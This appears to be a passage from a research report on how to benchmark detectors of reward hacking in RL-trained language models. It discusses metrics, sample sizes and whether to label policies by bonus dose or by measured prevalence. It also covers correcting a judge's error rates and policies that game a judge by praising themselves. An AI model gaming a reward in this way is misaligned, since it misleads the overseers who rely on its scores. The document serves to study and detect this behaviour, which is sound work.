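A graded test would give a detector many policies with different amounts of hacking and compare its scores with the true amounts. Three measures would cover most of what users need.

Rank correlation shows whether policies that hack more get higher scores, but it ignores the size of the errors. In the CHERRL test, RHDA-Plus and Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus or Sonnet all put the six onsets in the right order, although their total errors ranged from 120 to 269 steps. Chance differences between runs also limit how high the correlation can go. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of each training recipe to predict the onsets of five others, the correlation between the two rankings of recipes was only 0.67. Their simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, reached 0.85, probably because it could average over 100 simulated runs per recipe.

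When a calibrated detector reports 30% for a group of policies, their average prevalence is about 30%. A simple way to score this is the average squared difference between reported and true prevalence. For onsets, Deng and colleagues use pinball loss, which can penalise errors in one direction more than in the other. They ask for the step before which only 20% of runs reach onset, and they penalise an estimate that is too late four times as much as one that is too early by the same amount. This suits a developer who wants to stop a run before hacking takes over. Pinball loss can also score several percentiles of a prevalence estimate, which rewards detectors for reporting their uncertainty accurately.

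The smallest detectable prevalence is the lowest level that a detector can reliably tell from a clean control. It depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of hacks, and experimenters run them on 430 responses from a policy and 430 from a clean control. With Qwen 3.5 Flash's false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the smallest detectable prevalence is about 5%. With GPT-5 Nano's rate of 35.3%, it is about 17%. (Both figures allow a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.)

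These measures also need to specify the training step at which prevalence is measured. A high probe score at a checkpoint that hardly hacks is an error when evaluated against current prevalence, but a success when evaluated against prevalence 20 steps later.

### How many responses and how many runs

It takes surprisingly few responses to measure one policy. To distinguish prevalences p₁ and p₂, the number of responses needed from each policy is about

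7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (the significance level). For prevalences of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 responses per policy. It assumes independent responses, so they should come from 430 different prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other and provide less information.

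Comparing doses takes many more training runs than one might expect. Suppose that one bonus size gives an average prevalence of 20% and another 30%, and that runs with the same bonus differ by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The number of runs needed at each dose is about

7.85 × 2 × (standard deviation)² / (difference in averages)²

which is 7.85 × 2 × 100 / 100, or about 16. Sampling more responses from each run barely helps, because the differences between runs remain. With a standard deviation of 5 points, four runs per dose would be roughly enough, and with 20 points it would take 63.

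Generating 430 responses takes little computing time, but Deng and colleagues' training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49 hours of computing time on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 16 runs at each of two doses would take nearly 1,600 hours.

### Labelling by dose or by prevalence

Experimenters could label each policy by the size of the bonus it trained with (the dose) or by how often it uses the shortcut. They know the dose exactly before training begins, so they don't have to measure it, and no rule for recognising the shortcut can distort it. If they assign doses at random, any consistent difference in a detector's scores between doses must be an effect of the bonus.

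But the dose is a poor guide to how much an individual policy hacks if runs at the same dose vary. In the example with averages of 20% and 30%, if prevalence follows a bell curve, a random run at the lower dose would hack more than one at the higher dose about 24% of the time. A detector that measured prevalence perfectly would therefore appear to misrank about 24% of these pairs when scored against dose. The two CHERRL runs that never led to hacking would also get the same label as the six that did, since all eight used α = 0.5.

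Labelling by measured prevalence avoids this problem. If two runs at the same dose end at 15% and 40%, they provide two levels for the test. Experimenters don't need 16 runs per dose to test a detector, but they still need policies from enough separate runs to show that it works on more than one run.

The cost is that someone has to recognise the shortcut reliably. Suppose a rule catches 90% of self-praising responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would report 9.25% for a true prevalence of 5%, and 13.5% for a true prevalence of 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for such errors, which for prevalence is

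true prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This recovers 5% and 10% on average, but the rule's errors still make the two levels harder to separate. Experimenters would need about 870 responses per policy instead of 430, even if they knew the error rates exactly.

In practice, researchers have to estimate a rule's error rates from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the example of a rule with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. If this rule flags 30% of responses, the corrected prevalence is zero. Getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points then takes about 200 labelled responses, however many unlabelled responses there are.

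The error rates may also change from policy to policy. Suppose policy A praises itself in 40% of its responses and policy B in 50%. The rule catches 90% of A's self-praise but only 60% of B's, because B has switched to phrases that the rule often misses. With a false-alarm rate of 5% for both, the rule flags 39% of A's responses and 32.5% of B's. If experimenters correct both with A's error rates, they get 40% for A and 32% for B, which reverses the true order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when correcting a judge's estimates of two models' accuracy. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Experimenters therefore need some hand-labelled responses from every part of the series, including late checkpoints and strong doses.

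People can probably supply such labels, at least for simple shortcuts. Five CHERRL authors practised on examples, then independently rated 120 responses from four runs without knowing the training step or reward. They marked the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time, and only one response got both "absent" and "dominant". Outsiders without that practice might agree less. Harm would be harder to label. When two authors compared the clean judge's scores with their own at 24 training steps, the average difference was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This could hide a small loss of quality if the judge's errors are all in the same direction.

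Measured prevalence is a better label than the dose for testing detectors, if it is reported with a confidence interval and hand-checked error rates. The dose is more useful for deciding which policies to train and for checking that the bonus caused the hacking. Prevalence should be measured over all of a policy's responses. CHERRL's onset rule counts only those with nearly the highest proxy reward, and the bonus makes self-praising responses more likely to be in that group, so a percentage based on it would overstate how often the policy praises itself.

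### When a detector learns the planted feature

With either label, a detector can still learn to recognise self-praise instead of hacking. If it searches for the same phrases as the rule that produced the labels, it will make the same mistakes as the rule, and the test will count them as correct answers.

One remedy is to hold out features. For example, experimenters could train a detector on policies that exploit a preference for length or format, then test it on policies that exploit a preference for self-praise. Quan and colleagues did something similar with hacked/clean labels. They fine-tuned a detector on all but one of their sources and tested it on the one left out. Average AUROC improved for five of the six held-out sources. This suggests that some of what a detector learns transfers, but it doesn't show that a score of 30% would mean the same thing for a new shortcut.

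Another remedy is to include policies that show the feature for a legitimate reason. If the user asks for a closing statement that the answer meets every requirement, an honest policy will include one every time. A phrase counter would report 100% prevalence for this policy, but a detector of reward hacking should report close to zero. The series also needs a policy that hacks by other means and never praises itself.
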